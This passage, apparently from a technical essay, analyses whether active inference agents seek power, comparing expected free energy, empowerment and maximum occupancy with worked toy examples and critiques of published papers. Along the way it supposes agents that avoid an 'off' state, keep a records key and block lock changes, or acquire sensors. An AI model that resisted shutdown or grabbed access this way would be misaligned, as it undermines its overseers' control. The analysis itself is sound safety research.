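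If C gives the left room probability c and divides the rest equally among the other four endings, each of those has probability (1 − c)/4. Going left then has weight c^γ, and going right has weight 4 × ((1 − c)/4)^γ. The left room is the agent's favourite ending whenever c is above 0.2, but the bonus can still make going right more likely than going left.

| Precision γ | Bonus for going right (nats) | Right is more likely if c is below | Chance of going right if c = 0.3 |
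|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 32% |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.07% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

At γ = 1, each policy's probability equals the probability that C gives to its ending. The agent therefore goes right with probability 1 − c, the total probability that C gives to the endings on the right. At higher precision, the agent concentrates on its most preferred ending, so the number of alternatives matters less.

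Alternative policies add much weight to a first move only if they also lead to good endings, so they add almost nothing for an agent with one clear goal. Suppose C gives room 2 a probability of 0.6 and each other ending 0.1, with γ = 4. The three other policies that begin with going right then add about 0.2 per cent to the weight of the one that ends in room 2.

### Counting plans is different from measuring control

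In the hub, the bonus resembles empowerment because each policy leads to a different place. If the closed room on the left had four buttons that did nothing, four policies would begin with going left, one for each button. With equal preferences, the agent would then go left half the time, and the bonus for going right would disappear. The closed room's empowerment would still be 0 bits, because every button leaves the agent in the same place. The sum over policies counts action sequences, whereas empowerment counts the outcomes that the agent can tell apart and bring about.

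Longer plans make this worse. If the agent plans ten steps ahead and is still indifferent to where it ends up, 28 policies begin with going right and 262,144 begin with going left, because going left gives it four buttons at each of the nine remaining steps. The agent would shut itself in with the useless buttons more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The agent also still prefers the hub when it has no control there. Suppose every action it takes in the hub is equally likely to leave it in the hub or in any of the three rooms. The hub's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. But now each policy that goes right predicts four equally likely endings, which match an even C better than a single certain ending does, so its G falls from 1.61 to 0.22. At γ = 1 the agent goes right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when it controlled the doors.

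A designer can remove the bonus by changing what the agent's distribution over policies is compared with. The entropy term assumes a prior in which all complete sequences are equally likely. Suppose the prior instead divides probability equally among the actions available at each step. Left then has a prior probability of 1/2, and each of the four policies through the hub has 1/8. If G is the same for every policy, the agent goes left and right equally often. This change is easy to make because active inference already allows a fixed prior over policies, to represent habit. Because the effect depends on how the designer lists the actions, it is a poor basis for predicting that an agent will seek power.

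### Whether options that come later attract the agent

In the examples so far, the agent scores whole sequences of actions. The recursive scheme of *Sophisticated Inference* instead scores each action by adding its cost at the next step to the expected score of what follows, as *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) explains.

How much later options count depends on how the agent combines their scores. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), which applies the method to cooperating agents, gives the recursion. The agent predicts that it will choose each later action with probability proportional to exp(−G), and it averages G over these actions using those probabilities. The recursion has no term for the entropy of later actions.

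This removes the bonus. With equal preferences, each action in the hub has a G of 1.61, so their average equals the G of the closed room on the left, and the agent is equally likely to go left or right. If the left room has probability c under C and the rest is divided equally, the agent favours going right only when c is below 0.2, whatever its precision.

The bonus would return if the agent subtracted the entropy of its later choice from the average. In the hub this entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the result would be 1.61 − 1.39 = 0.22. Summing over the four policies with −(1/γ) ln Σ exp(−γG) gives the same value at γ = 1, so averaging and summing differ by exactly this entropy.

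At moderate precision, averaging can make extra options a drawback. Suppose C gives room 2 a probability of 0.6 and each other ending 0.1, with γ = 1. If the hub led only to room 2, going right would score 0.51 and the agent would go right 86 per cent of the time. If the agent can also wait or enter the other two rooms, it predicts that it will sometimes choose one of those options instead. The score for going right then worsens from 0.51 to 1.11, and the agent goes right only 77 per cent of the time. With the same options, an agent that adds up whole sequences would go right 90 per cent of the time.

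Uncertainty over present plans therefore doesn't generally make an agent prefer future states with many available plans, though it does if the agent scores complete action sequences at moderate precision. An agent that plans recursively gains nothing from the number of options itself, but it can still value an option for what it may achieve, for example if it will find out later which door it needs.

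### An agent that does value future options

The *maximum occupancy principle* supplies the missing term and drops the preferences altogether. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent's goal is to follow as wide a variety of paths through actions and states as it can. They score a state by

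V(s) = E Σ δᵗ [α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s, A)]

The sum runs over all future time steps t, and the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. H(A|s) is the *action entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is in state s. H(S′|s, A) measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. In this work, a policy is a rule that gives action probabilities for each state, as in reinforcement learning.

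Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that entropy is the only measure of variety that gives more credit for rarer steps, changes smoothly and adds up along a path. In most of their experiments α = 1 and β = 0, so only action entropy counts. The best attainable value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = ln Σ exp(δ E[V(s′)])

where the sum runs over the available actions and s′ is the next state. This is the kind of sum that gave going right its bonus, now repeated at every future step.

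In the original hub building, a closed room has one action and a value of 0, while the hub has a value of about 4.27 with δ = 0.99. The agent goes right 98.6 per cent of the time and then has about a 96 per cent chance of waiting in the hub at each step. An empowerment maximizer would wait forever, but this agent eventually enters a closed room because trying a door also adds variety.

Like the policy count, the principle has the weakness of giving value to useless actions. If the closed room contains four useless buttons, it offers four actions at every step forever. This gives the room a value of 138.6, so the agent would almost always go left. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment by favouring predictable results. That wouldn't help here, because pressing a useless button has a perfectly predictable result.

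They acknowledge and defend their agent's preference for states with more available actions. When they replaced action entropy with a measure relative to an even choice among the available actions, all states became equally good, including death, where the agent has only one action. In simulation, this agent behaved like a random walker and soon died. In their theory, the original agent therefore tries to survive because it values having more actions available.

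A positive β can draw the agent to places where it has no control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a room where every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring position. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, although those that gave enough weight to the distant future avoided it because they couldn't reliably reach food from inside. In another experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, the agent loosened its control by leaving the fence open nearly all the time, even though this meant less variety in its own actions. The pet's position was part of the state, so a free pet made the next state less predictable.

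The agent also does not gather resources without limit. In a four-room building, food was useful to it only for staying able to move, so it ate often if it could store only a little energy and mostly ignored the food if it could store a lot.

### Comparisons in worlds the agent can fully see

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agent with an empowerment maximizer and an agent that minimizes expected free energy. One test used the four-room building, where each room has 5 × 5 cells and food in one corner. The agents have up to nine actions, spend one unit of energy per step, can store 100 units and die when they run out. The empowerment maximizer looked five steps ahead and the free-energy agent looked 200 steps ahead. The free-energy agent preferred all states almost equally, but favored the food slightly.

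The maximum occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms. The empowerment maximizer alternated between the middle of its room, from which it could reach the most places, and the food, which it needed when its energy ran low. The free-energy agent settled on the food.

In the other test, the agents pushed a cart along a short track to keep a hinged pole from falling. They died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached either end. The free-energy agent preferred all living states equally. It kept the pole near upright, as did the empowerment maximizer, which chose sequences of three pushes. The maximum occupancy agent swung the pole widely from side to side.

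Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that expected free energy has no term for action entropy. They prove that the best policy is deterministic unless several actions tie. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step, the expected score is a weighted average of the scores of the available actions, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the action with the lowest score. They also show that if every action has only one possible result and the horizon is infinite, a discounted version of the free-energy agent is an ordinary reward maximizer with ln C as its reward.

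Both results are correct for the simulated agent. But that agent always takes the best action, which corresponds to unlimited precision, so even a slight preference for the food determines what it does. With a precision of 1, such a small difference would barely affect the agent's choice on any single step. The four-room test therefore only shows how active inference behaves when precision is unlimited.

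Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz compared the three approaches again in a 2023 workshop paper, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*. Kiefer describes their test as a toy problem in which the maximum occupancy agents explored aggressively and still seemed to pursue goals. The agents could see the whole state in this test too.

### Kiefer's reply

Kiefer answers that the comparison leaves out part of active inference. Expected free energy scores policies, but a full active inference agent also infers a distribution over them, and the generalized free energy it minimizes rewards policy entropy. On his view, the main difference between the two theories is that active inference makes explicit the constraint that keeps the agent alive, which maximum occupancy leaves implicit. He also relies on a claimed equivalence with empowerment, but his point about policy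 entropy doesn't depend on it.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the agent plans. The entropy of a distribution over whole sequences includes the entropy of later actions. In the hub example with equal preferences, the five policies have an entropy of 1.61 nats, of which 0.50 comes from the choice between left and right and 1.11 from the choice the agent expects to make afterwards. An agent that scores complete sequences therefore values later variety, and its first move is the same as that of a maximum occupancy agent that looks two steps ahead without discounting. Kiefer is right about this agent. But a recursive planner that averages G leaves out the entropy of its later choices, even if it picks its next action at random from a broad distribution, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues are right about that planner.

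Kiefer objects that the agents in the experiments can fully observe the state of the world, whereas active inference is meant for agents that must infer it. Full observation makes the ambiguity term, one of the two parts of G, zero everywhere, so the comparison tests only the preferences. He also objects that setting β = 0 leaves out state entropy. This objection is weaker, because each action in the four-room building and the cart task has one certain result, so the state entropy would be zero whatever its weight.

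Kiefer's deeper objection is to how the simulations treat death, as a state with one action and no entropy, which makes it unattractive. Physically, a dying organism breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. Kiefer argues that an agent that wanted entropy for its own sake should therefore find death attractive, unless something already separates the agent from its environment. He finds this hidden constraint in the division of the world into the agent's actions and everything else.

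The objection is strongest against versions that reward state entropy. With β = 0, the decay of the body doesn't count, and a dead agent has no actions to vary. But the objection still shows that the survival instinct depends on how the designer models death. The same applies to being switched off. An agent that maximizes action entropy will avoid an "off" state that allows only one action, and it has no preference prior that a designer could use to make that state acceptable.

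### A comparison with hidden food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, repeated the comparison in a world that the agent can only partly see. The agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It spends one unit of energy per step, can store up to 30 and gains 15 from a meal. At each step, a full source has a 20 per cent chance of emptying and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only when standing on it. Anywhere else, its signal about that source is equally likely to indicate food or no food.

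The ambiguity term now matters, because it favours standing on a food source, where the agent can see what is there. The agent's preferences are equal over all positions and energy levels, except that they give running out of energy a very low probability. Risk here is measured over states rather than observations. The agent plans recursively and averages G over its later actions, so it gets no bonus for later entropy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied the agent's precision from 0.5 to 10.

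| | Active inference, precision 0.5 | Active inference, precision 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 539 steps | 4,883 steps |
| Entropy of positions visited | 2.7 nats | 0.7 nats |

Higher precision made the agent live longer by keeping it in one place. At a precision of 1 or less, the agent visited both food sources in 80 to 85 per cent of episodes and typically covered 22 or 23 of the 25 cells. At 2.5, it reached the second source in only 5 per cent of episodes. At 10, it spent 99.8 per cent of its time at a single source.

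The clearest comparison is at a precision of 0.8, where the active inference agent and the maximum occupancy agent lived about equally long and varied their actions by similar amounts. The active inference agent made 3.8 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent. It stood on a source 41 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent, and was two or more steps from food 22 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent.

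Varied actions therefore don't imply that an agent keeps using distant options. Even at a precision of 2.5, when the agent was well fed, its action entropy was 60 per cent of the maximum, yet it moved back and forth around one corner and almost never went to the other source.

This addresses Kiefer's objection about full observation, and active inference still produces the more settled agent. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two agents' objectives differ both in whether they include the entropy of later actions and in whether they include ambiguity. Ambiguity alone would keep an agent near the food. Testing an active inference agent that subtracts the entropy of its later actions from G would separate the two explanations, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't do this.

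They found that the empowerment maximizer behaved similarly to the active inference agent, also staying near one source. But it planned only five steps ahead, and the sources are eight steps apart, so it could never take the second source into account. With five actions, planning five steps requires comparing 3,125 sequences, and planning ten would require comparing nearly ten million. The empowerment maximizer may have stayed in one corner more because of the computation that longer plans require than because of its objective.

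The results also depended on the penalty for dying, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set by assigning a value of G to a dead agent. The value consistent with their chosen preferences was about 1,382, but it made the agent very cautious and nearly deterministic when its energy was low. They used 100 instead, which let the agent both survive and explore. When they set the penalty to zero, agents with a precision below about 2.5 rated being nearly starved as better than being well fed. The maximum occupancy agent also gives death a value of zero, but it still avoids death because staying alive is the only way to have further choices. The active inference agents had no such reason to avoid death, and without a penalty, the spread in their choices did not help keep them alive.

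## Whether seeking information amounts to seeking control

An active inference agent has a reason to learn regardless of its preferences (C), because epistemic value lowers expected free energy (G). An agent that learns how a machine works can also do more with it. If learning always brought control, curiosity would be a kind of intrinsic power-seeking, even in an agent with no preference among outcomes.

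### How curiosity steers action

An agent can be ignorant of hidden states or of its model's *parameters*, the fixed numbers that describe how states produce observations or how one state leads to another. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both with a cup of tea. The agent may not know whether the tea has milk in it, which is a hidden state, or what milky tea tastes like, which the parameters describe.

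Epistemic value covers hidden states. For agents that also learn parameters, G has a further term, called *novelty*:

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − epistemic value − novelty

Novelty is the information the agent expects to gain about the parameters from its observations. It equals the entropy of the agent's overall prediction minus the average entropy that prediction would have if the agent knew the parameters. Suppose a button turns a lamp red with some fixed but unknown probability, and green otherwise. If the agent starts out considering every probability equally likely, the first press has a novelty of 0.193 nats. After eight presses, half of them red, the next has a novelty of 0.048 nats, and after 98, again half red, it has 0.005. The next colour is still as hard to predict as the first, but the agent expects to learn almost nothing about the button from seeing it.

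Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated an agent that chose between two arms of a maze: a safe arm that always gave a small reward, and a risky arm that gave a large reward with unknown probability. When the true probability was 50 per cent, the agent mostly tried the risky arm for about ten trials, then settled on the safe one, which suited its preferences better. When the probability was 75 per cent, it kept choosing the risky arm. Without the novelty term, an agent with high precision never discovered that the risky arm was better.

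In another version, the risky arm paid out either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, and a cue showed which rate applied. When the rate changed at random on every trial, the agent always checked the cue before choosing an arm.

### Why knowledge can raise control

An agent faces a panel with one button for a red light and one for a green light, but doesn't know which is which. Each press seems equally likely to produce either colour, so the agent's subjective empowerment, calculated from its beliefs, is 0 bits. The first press reveals the wiring, which gives that press an epistemic value of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The agent now knows what both buttons do, so gaining this information has raised its subjective empowerment to 1 bit.

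A short derivation shows how far the example generalizes. Let Z be a signal that the agent receives before it acts, and suppose that Z is independent of the action A and leaves the agent's situation unchanged. Then

I(A; O | Z) = I(A; O, Z) ≥ I(A; O)

The equality holds because A and Z are independent. The inequality holds because observing O and Z together can't reveal less about the action than observing O alone. After seeing Z, the agent can also choose the best distribution of actions for that signal, which can't decrease the left-hand side. An agent therefore never expects its subjective empowerment to fall from seeing a signal it can observe without giving anything up.

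A particular signal can still lower the agent's subjective empowerment. Suppose the agent knows which button should produce which colour but thinks there is an even chance that the panel is disconnected, in which case the colours are random. Its subjective empowerment is 0.19 bits. Testing the panel doesn't change how well it works, but will raise the agent's subjective empowerment to 1 bit or reduce it to 0, for an average of 0.5.

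Knowledge also helps an agent attain its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relates its argument to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. An ordinary utility maximizer therefore seeks information as a means to something else. An active inference agent has that reason too, but it will also give something up to get information it can't use.

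Curiosity can help simulated agents gain useful knowledge. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), agents had to discover a hidden rule. Those that valued information about models and parameters found the rule in 19.4 trials, compared with 28.5 for those that didn't. About half of the agents that also placed no value on information about hidden states failed to find the rule within 64 trials.

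### The T-maze study

Wilson and colleagues tested the link between curiosity and control in a small T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and a coin toss decides which is which. The agent can go left, go right or go to a cue. It can make four observations: cheese, shock, and the signs "left" and "right", which appear at the cue and show where the cheese is. Both arms are absorbing states, so an agent that enters one will see the same thing from then on, whatever it does.

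The agent has two moves but plans only one step ahead, so foreseeing the cheese can't be its reason for choosing the cue. It chooses the cue because the cue has an epistemic value of 1 bit. In Wilson and colleagues' model, entering an arm has an epistemic value of 0.

They then calculated how much control the agent believes it has at each stage:

| Situation | What the agent's actions can bring about | Empowerment |
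|---|---|---|
| At the start | A sign, or an even chance of cheese or shock | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| In either arm | More of the same observation | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | The sign, the cheese or the shock, as it chooses | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

At the start, the left and right arms each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. After seeing the cue, the agent knows which arm is which, so it has three options. Wilson and colleagues call these levels intermediate, low and high agency, and base proposals for AI governance on them.

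The figures are for subjective potential empowerment, which is calculated from the agent's beliefs and assumes it can choose its actions freely. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure *true* empowerment, which is what the agent can do given its mistakes and preferences, but they have no working definition of it. They set the agent's beliefs to the true probabilities so that subjective and objective empowerment would be equal. This works if the coin toss hasn't yet decided the maze's layout. Once the cheese is in place, an observer who knows where it is would calculate 1.585 bits at the start, because each action already has its own certain result. By that calculation, the agent learns more about its options from the cue but doesn't gain any new ones.

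The added knowledge is still valuable to an agent that wants cheese, which it finds half the time without the cue and every time with it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a T-maze over 200 episodes for each method. Agents using any of the three methods with an epistemic term visited the cue in every episode and always reached the correct arm, whereas agents without the term went straight to an arm.

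### Whether the agent keeps the control it gains

Wilson and colleagues conclude that empowerment is unnecessary as a separate objective, because minimizing free energy already produces accurate beliefs, along with actions that preserve the agent's capacity to form them. This claim is weaker than saying that the two objectives are the same, but the agent's second move is still evidence against it.

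Suppose the agent's preference distribution, C, gives cheese a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three observations 0.1. After the cue, going to the cheese has an expected free energy, G, of 0.36 nats, and either alternative has a G of 2.30 nats. The agent minimizes G, so it goes to the cheese, and its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 0. An empowerment maximizer would instead stay at the cue indefinitely.

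This loss can occur even without preferences. If C gives all four observations the same probability, the agent goes to the cue, where its empowerment is high, only out of curiosity. Once there, it knows what every action will do, so all three actions have the same G and it has no reason to stay. It then enters an arm two times out of three, whatever its precision.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say that an agent that prefers to see the same observation repeatedly will enter an arm first and lose its empowerment, and that a cheese-loving agent always has an *actual* empowerment of 0 because it will always choose the cue and then the cheese. They use potential empowerment instead because they want their hypothesis to hold for agents in general.

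The result also depends on how Wilson and colleagues describe the maze. In the T-maze supplied with pymdp, a software package for active inference, each observation combines the agent's position, the reward and the context, giving 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible observations. Each action leads to a different set of them, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves, and the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues built their smaller maze partly for this reason. They suggest calculating empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about, which in pymdp means the reward. The cue would then increase empowerment, but empowerment would measure control over those observations, not control in general.

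Their model of the arms raises another difficulty. They treat both arms as a single hidden state that shows cheese or shock at random, so the agent learns nothing by entering one. Yet they also say that an agent that sees cheese in an arm will see cheese forever. That first observation is informative because it reveals everything the agent will see later, which is the same argument they use to show that the cue is informative. If the model had separate states for being trapped with the cheese and with the shock, entering an arm would also have an epistemic value of 1 bit. A one-step planner would then have no epistemic reason to prefer the cue and would have to choose based on its preferences.

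### A coin device and a button panel

In the maze, the cue offers both information and control, so it can't show which of them attracts the agent. Two devices can separate them. One has a single action, which shows heads or tails at random. The other has two buttons, one that always produces a red light and one that always produces a green light, and the agent knows which is which. C gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4.

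| Device | Epistemic value of using it | G of using it | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin device | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats | 0.693 | 0 bits |
| Button panel | 0 for either press | 1.386 | 1 bit |

Seeking information and seeking control lead to different choices here. An empowerment maximizer goes to the panel, but the active inference agent gives the coin a lower G than either button. At precision γ = 1, it chooses the coin and the panel equally often, because the panel's two buttons count as separate policies and their combined weight equals the coin's. At γ = 4, it chooses the coin 89 per cent of the time, and this proportion approaches 100 per cent as precision rises.

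The agent's attraction to the coin is a version of the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent gets stuck watching random pictures. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the problem to confusing uncertainty that more data would reduce with randomness that no data can remove. Novelty avoids this confusion because it shrinks as the agent learns that the coin is fair, but epistemic value doesn't always avoid it. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) point out that for an agent that sees its state exactly, epistemic value equals the entropy of the predicted state, which never fades if the world is random. They prove that such an agent can keep choosing a worse action forever, even if it knows all the probabilities and rewards.

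The same thing can happen with the two devices. Suppose C gives red a probability of 0.35, green 0.25, and heads and tails 0.2 each. Red is the agent's favourite outcome, but pressing the button for red has a G of 1.05, while tossing the coin has a G of 0.92. The coin has the lower G whenever red is less than twice as probable under C as each side of the coin.

A designer could remove the coin's attraction by changing only the agent's model. In the example, the side that lands face up is a hidden state, which the agent learns by looking. If the model instead has just one state, "at the device", which produces heads or tails at random, the agent learns nothing about the state from the observation. The epistemic value is then 0, the ambiguity is 0.693, and the coin has the same G as a button. Wilson and colleagues model the arms of the maze in this second way.

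Kandemir and Çelikok give another example of an agent that gains information without gaining control. The agent is unsure which observations each hidden state can produce. It prefers an inferior action that shows it many different observations, and if there are enough of them, it keeps choosing that action in every episode. It continues to learn which observations the states produce, but this doesn't make it better at anything.

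### When curiosity gives an agent a reason to acquire things

Curiosity can still lead an agent to acquire the means of learning. Suppose a boiler is equally likely to be on or off, and the agent can see which only if it installs a camera. Installing it costs 1 nat in preferred outcomes, and the agent can then look at the boiler ten times. What the camera is worth depends on how often the boiler switches and on how the agent plans:

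| Chance that the boiler switches between looks | Epistemic value to a recursive planner | Epistemic value to a whole-sequence planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 nats | 6.93 nats |
| 1 in 5 | 5.20 nats | 6.93 nats |
| 1 in 2 | 6.93 nats | 6.93 nats |

A recursive planner, as in sophisticated inference, accounts for how the first look will change its beliefs. If the boiler never switches, later looks add no information, so the camera isn't worth its cost. If the boiler often switches, each look is informative and the agent installs the camera. A planner that scores whole sequences predicts the boiler's state at each step without allowing for what it will have seen by then. It counts the same discovery ten times, so it installs the camera even if the boiler never switches.

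An agent seeks a better sensor only if its model allows its actions to change how well it sees. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows this for models with linear equations and normally distributed noise. In these models, epistemic value affects what the agent does when the sensor noise depends on the agent's state and the agent can move to where it sees better, but not when the noise is fixed. A designer could therefore prevent this motive by treating sensor quality as fixed, but the agent would then never look for a better view.

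Access works similarly, but its epistemic value depends on the planning horizon. The agent learns nothing just by taking the key to a records room, so a one-step planner has no epistemic reason to take it. A two-step planner can count what it will read in the room. Once it has read everything, the key has no more epistemic value. If new records arrive every day, the agent has a lasting reason to keep the key and to stop anyone from changing the lock. That resembles an empowerment maximizer's interest in unlocked doors, except that the agent would give up the key if it got a daily copy of the records instead.

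The case is weaker for computing resources. Epistemic value measures how much an agent would learn from observations if it drew the right conclusions from them. A faster processor provides no new observations, and the standard model has no variable for how well or how fast the agent reasons. The agent would want more computing power only if a designer added such a variable, or if its model linked computing power to outcomes it prefers or to places where it could learn more.

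Some authors expect a broader link between curiosity and power. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues that curiosity creates pressure for agents to expand their capabilities, since they may benefit from seeing more, doing more and delegating more. But it defines curiosity as interest in patterns the agent can currently get better at predicting or compressing, so an agent's abilities limit what it can be curious about, and computing power matters more directly than it does in G. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) uses active inference to argue that social power and the capacity to process information reinforce each other, partly because powerful people can rely on others to do work for them. The argument is conceptual and concerns human societies, where information often does give people influence over others.

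*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) explains common instrumental goals in terms of curiosity and empowerment. It attributes self-preservation to both, but resource acquisition to empowerment alone. It also adds empowerment to the agent's objective as a separate term, which Wilson and colleagues consider unnecessary. The camera and key examples show that curiosity can also explain some resource acquisition, as long as the resource helps the agent observe something it doesn't yet know.

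### When curiosity runs out

Curiosity about a fixed fact fades as the agent becomes sure of it. If the agent is 99 per cent sure what a cue will show, checking it yields only 0.056 nats of information on average. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) followed this process in an agent at a junction. One branch led to a gate whose workings the agent didn't know, and the other led to a cue that showed which of two reward conditions applied on that trial. What the agent learned about the gate carried over between trials, but the reward condition was new each time. The agent went to the gate at first, then probed it less and visited the cue more as it learned how the gate worked. A standard planner probed the gate for the last time on trial 15, and an agent that already knew how the gate worked never probed it.

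In that experiment, stronger curiosity also reduced accuracy. An agent that gave more weight to information probed for longer than the standard planner and chose correctly in 90.5 per cent of trials, compared with 95.5 per cent for the standard planner.

Curiosity can also fade too soon. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that after N tries of an action, novelty falls in proportion to 1/N, while the error in the agent's estimate of the action's value falls only in proportion to 1/√N. The agent can therefore lose interest in an action while its estimate is still badly wrong. In a four-state world constructed for the proof, an agent that always takes the action with the best score has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action. Replacing novelty with its square root, suitably scaled, corrects this. The paper is a preprint, and AI systems found its counterexamples, though Kandemir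 and Çelikok say they checked the work repeatedly.

Designers can also control when curiosity stops. The method in *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) keeps the weight on information high while the agent lacks knowledge that matters to its decision, and lowers the weight once the agent has that knowledge. Such an agent would have less reason to keep a camera after making the decision it needed the camera for.

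### When a changing world keeps curiosity going

The food in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid world kept changing, yet their high-precision active inference agent stayed at one source. Standing on a source lowers ambiguity by 0.69 nats, and this advantage does not diminish over time.

Counting information gained gives the same result. A source keeps its state with probability 0.8 at each step, so an agent that stays and watches gains about 0.50 nats per step, or 4.0 nats over eight steps. An agent that spends those eight steps walking to the other source learns nothing on the way and gains at most 0.69 nats when it arrives. Because the sources keep changing, the agent has a lasting reason to stay where it can observe one well, but not to extend its reach.

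Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a richer environment, where many different things are uncertain, but they didn't test this. If they are right, it would matter for resource acquisition, because having many sensors and access to many places would help an agent keep track of many changing things at once.

None of these experiments measures whether curiosity makes an agent acquire resources. The agents can visit a cue, a gate or a food source, but they can't obtain a lasting means of learning more. A direct test would offer an agent a permanent sensor, useful only for gathering information, in exchange for a known penalty, and would run in both a changing world and an unchanging one. If the boiler example is right, a recursive planner will accept the penalty only in the changing world, while a planner that scores whole sequences will accept it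 in both.

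## Claims that minimizing free energy is the same as maximizing empowerment

Preferences, policy entropy and curiosity each lead an active inference agent towards control in some worlds and away from it in others. Several authors make the stronger claim that free energy and empowerment are the same objective, or that one contains the other. If they are right, active inference agents seek power for its own sake, whatever their preferences. The derivations behind these claims are short enough to check line by line.

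### When all policies are equally risky

Friston and his co-authors, in the appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*, call empowerment a special case of active inference that applies when all policies are equally risky. The quantity involved is the generalized free energy, the average G minus the policy entropy. In the appendix they measure risk over final states s and multiply the ambiguity by a number β:

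G(π, β) = KL(Q(s|π) ‖ P(s)) + β E[H(P(o|s))]

P(s) is the preferred distribution over final states, and β = 1 gives the usual state-based score. They then look for a steady state, in which the distribution of final states no longer depends on where the agent started. This requires a β that makes the second term, averaged over policies, equal to H(π|s). H(π|s) is the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed that remains once its final state is known. The generalized free energy then becomes

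F = average risk + H(π|s) − H(π) = average risk − I(π; s)

If every policy has the same risk, the average risk is constant, so the distribution over policies that minimizes F also maximizes I(π; s). That maximum is the agent's empowerment over final states.

The algebra is correct, but it only determines how an agent spreads its choices from its current state, whereas an empowerment maximizer uses the maximum to compare states. An agent that samples a policy from the maximizing distribution can lose its control by following that policy. In the hub example with equal preferences, such an agent gives each of the five endings a probability of 1/5, so four times out of five it ends in a closed room, where its empowerment is 0. The empowerment maximizer goes to the hub and waits there.

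The result also depends on β. An ordinary active inference agent has β = 1, and if all its policies have the same G, it chooses among them evenly. That maximizes H(π), which is the sum of I(π; s) and H(π|s), so policies that all end in the same place count as much as policies that end in different places. Suppose the closed room on the left again has four useless buttons. The agent then has eight equally good policies and ends in the left room half the time, which gives I(π; s) = 2 bits. Spreading its choices evenly over the five endings would give 2.32 bits. Changing β can't fix this. The agent sees clearly where it is, so its ambiguity is zero, and multiplying zero by β can't produce the positive H(π|s) that the buttons create.

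Another result in the same appendix suggests the opposite. Friston and his co-authors show that, if the agent's prior over policies favours unambiguous states, the generalized free energy is at least the risk of the overall predicted outcomes plus the mutual information between policies and outcomes. They add that policies and outcomes become independent when the free energy reaches its lower bound. The agent then has no control over its outcomes, because they don't depend on its policy.

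The two results are compatible because the average risk already includes control:

average risk = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) + I(π; s)

Here Q(s) is the distribution of final states over all the agent's policies together. Substituting this into the steady-state formula cancels the mutual information and leaves F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)). F therefore depends only on how well the agent's final states match its preferences overall, and control is only one way to achieve that match. For example, an agent that prefers five places equally and has a single action, which takes it to each place one time in five, has F = 0 and an empowerment of 0 bits. An agent that chooses evenly among five reliable actions, one for each place, also has F = 0, but its empowerment is 2.32 bits. The two terms cancel unless risk is assumed to be equal, and these agents violate that assumption because the random action has a risk of 0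 and each reliable action has a risk of 1.61 nats.

### How often policies are equally risky

In a world where each action has one certain result, policies are equally risky only if C gives the same probability to every outcome the agent could bring about. If C were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie would be zero. An organism also has policies that would kill it, and C gives their outcomes extremely low probability.

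Equal preferences don't give every policy the same risk if outcomes are uncertain. When C is equal over N outcomes, the risk of a policy is ln N minus the entropy of its predicted outcomes, so less predictable policies have lower risk. Suppose that in the hub building the door to room 1 jams half the time and leaves the agent in the hub. Trying that door has a risk of 0.92 nats, compared with 1.61 for every other policy. At a precision of γ = 1, the agent is twice as likely to try the faulty door as to choose any other policy. The fault lowers the hub's empowerment from 2 bits to 1.70, so an empowerment maximizer would count it as a loss.

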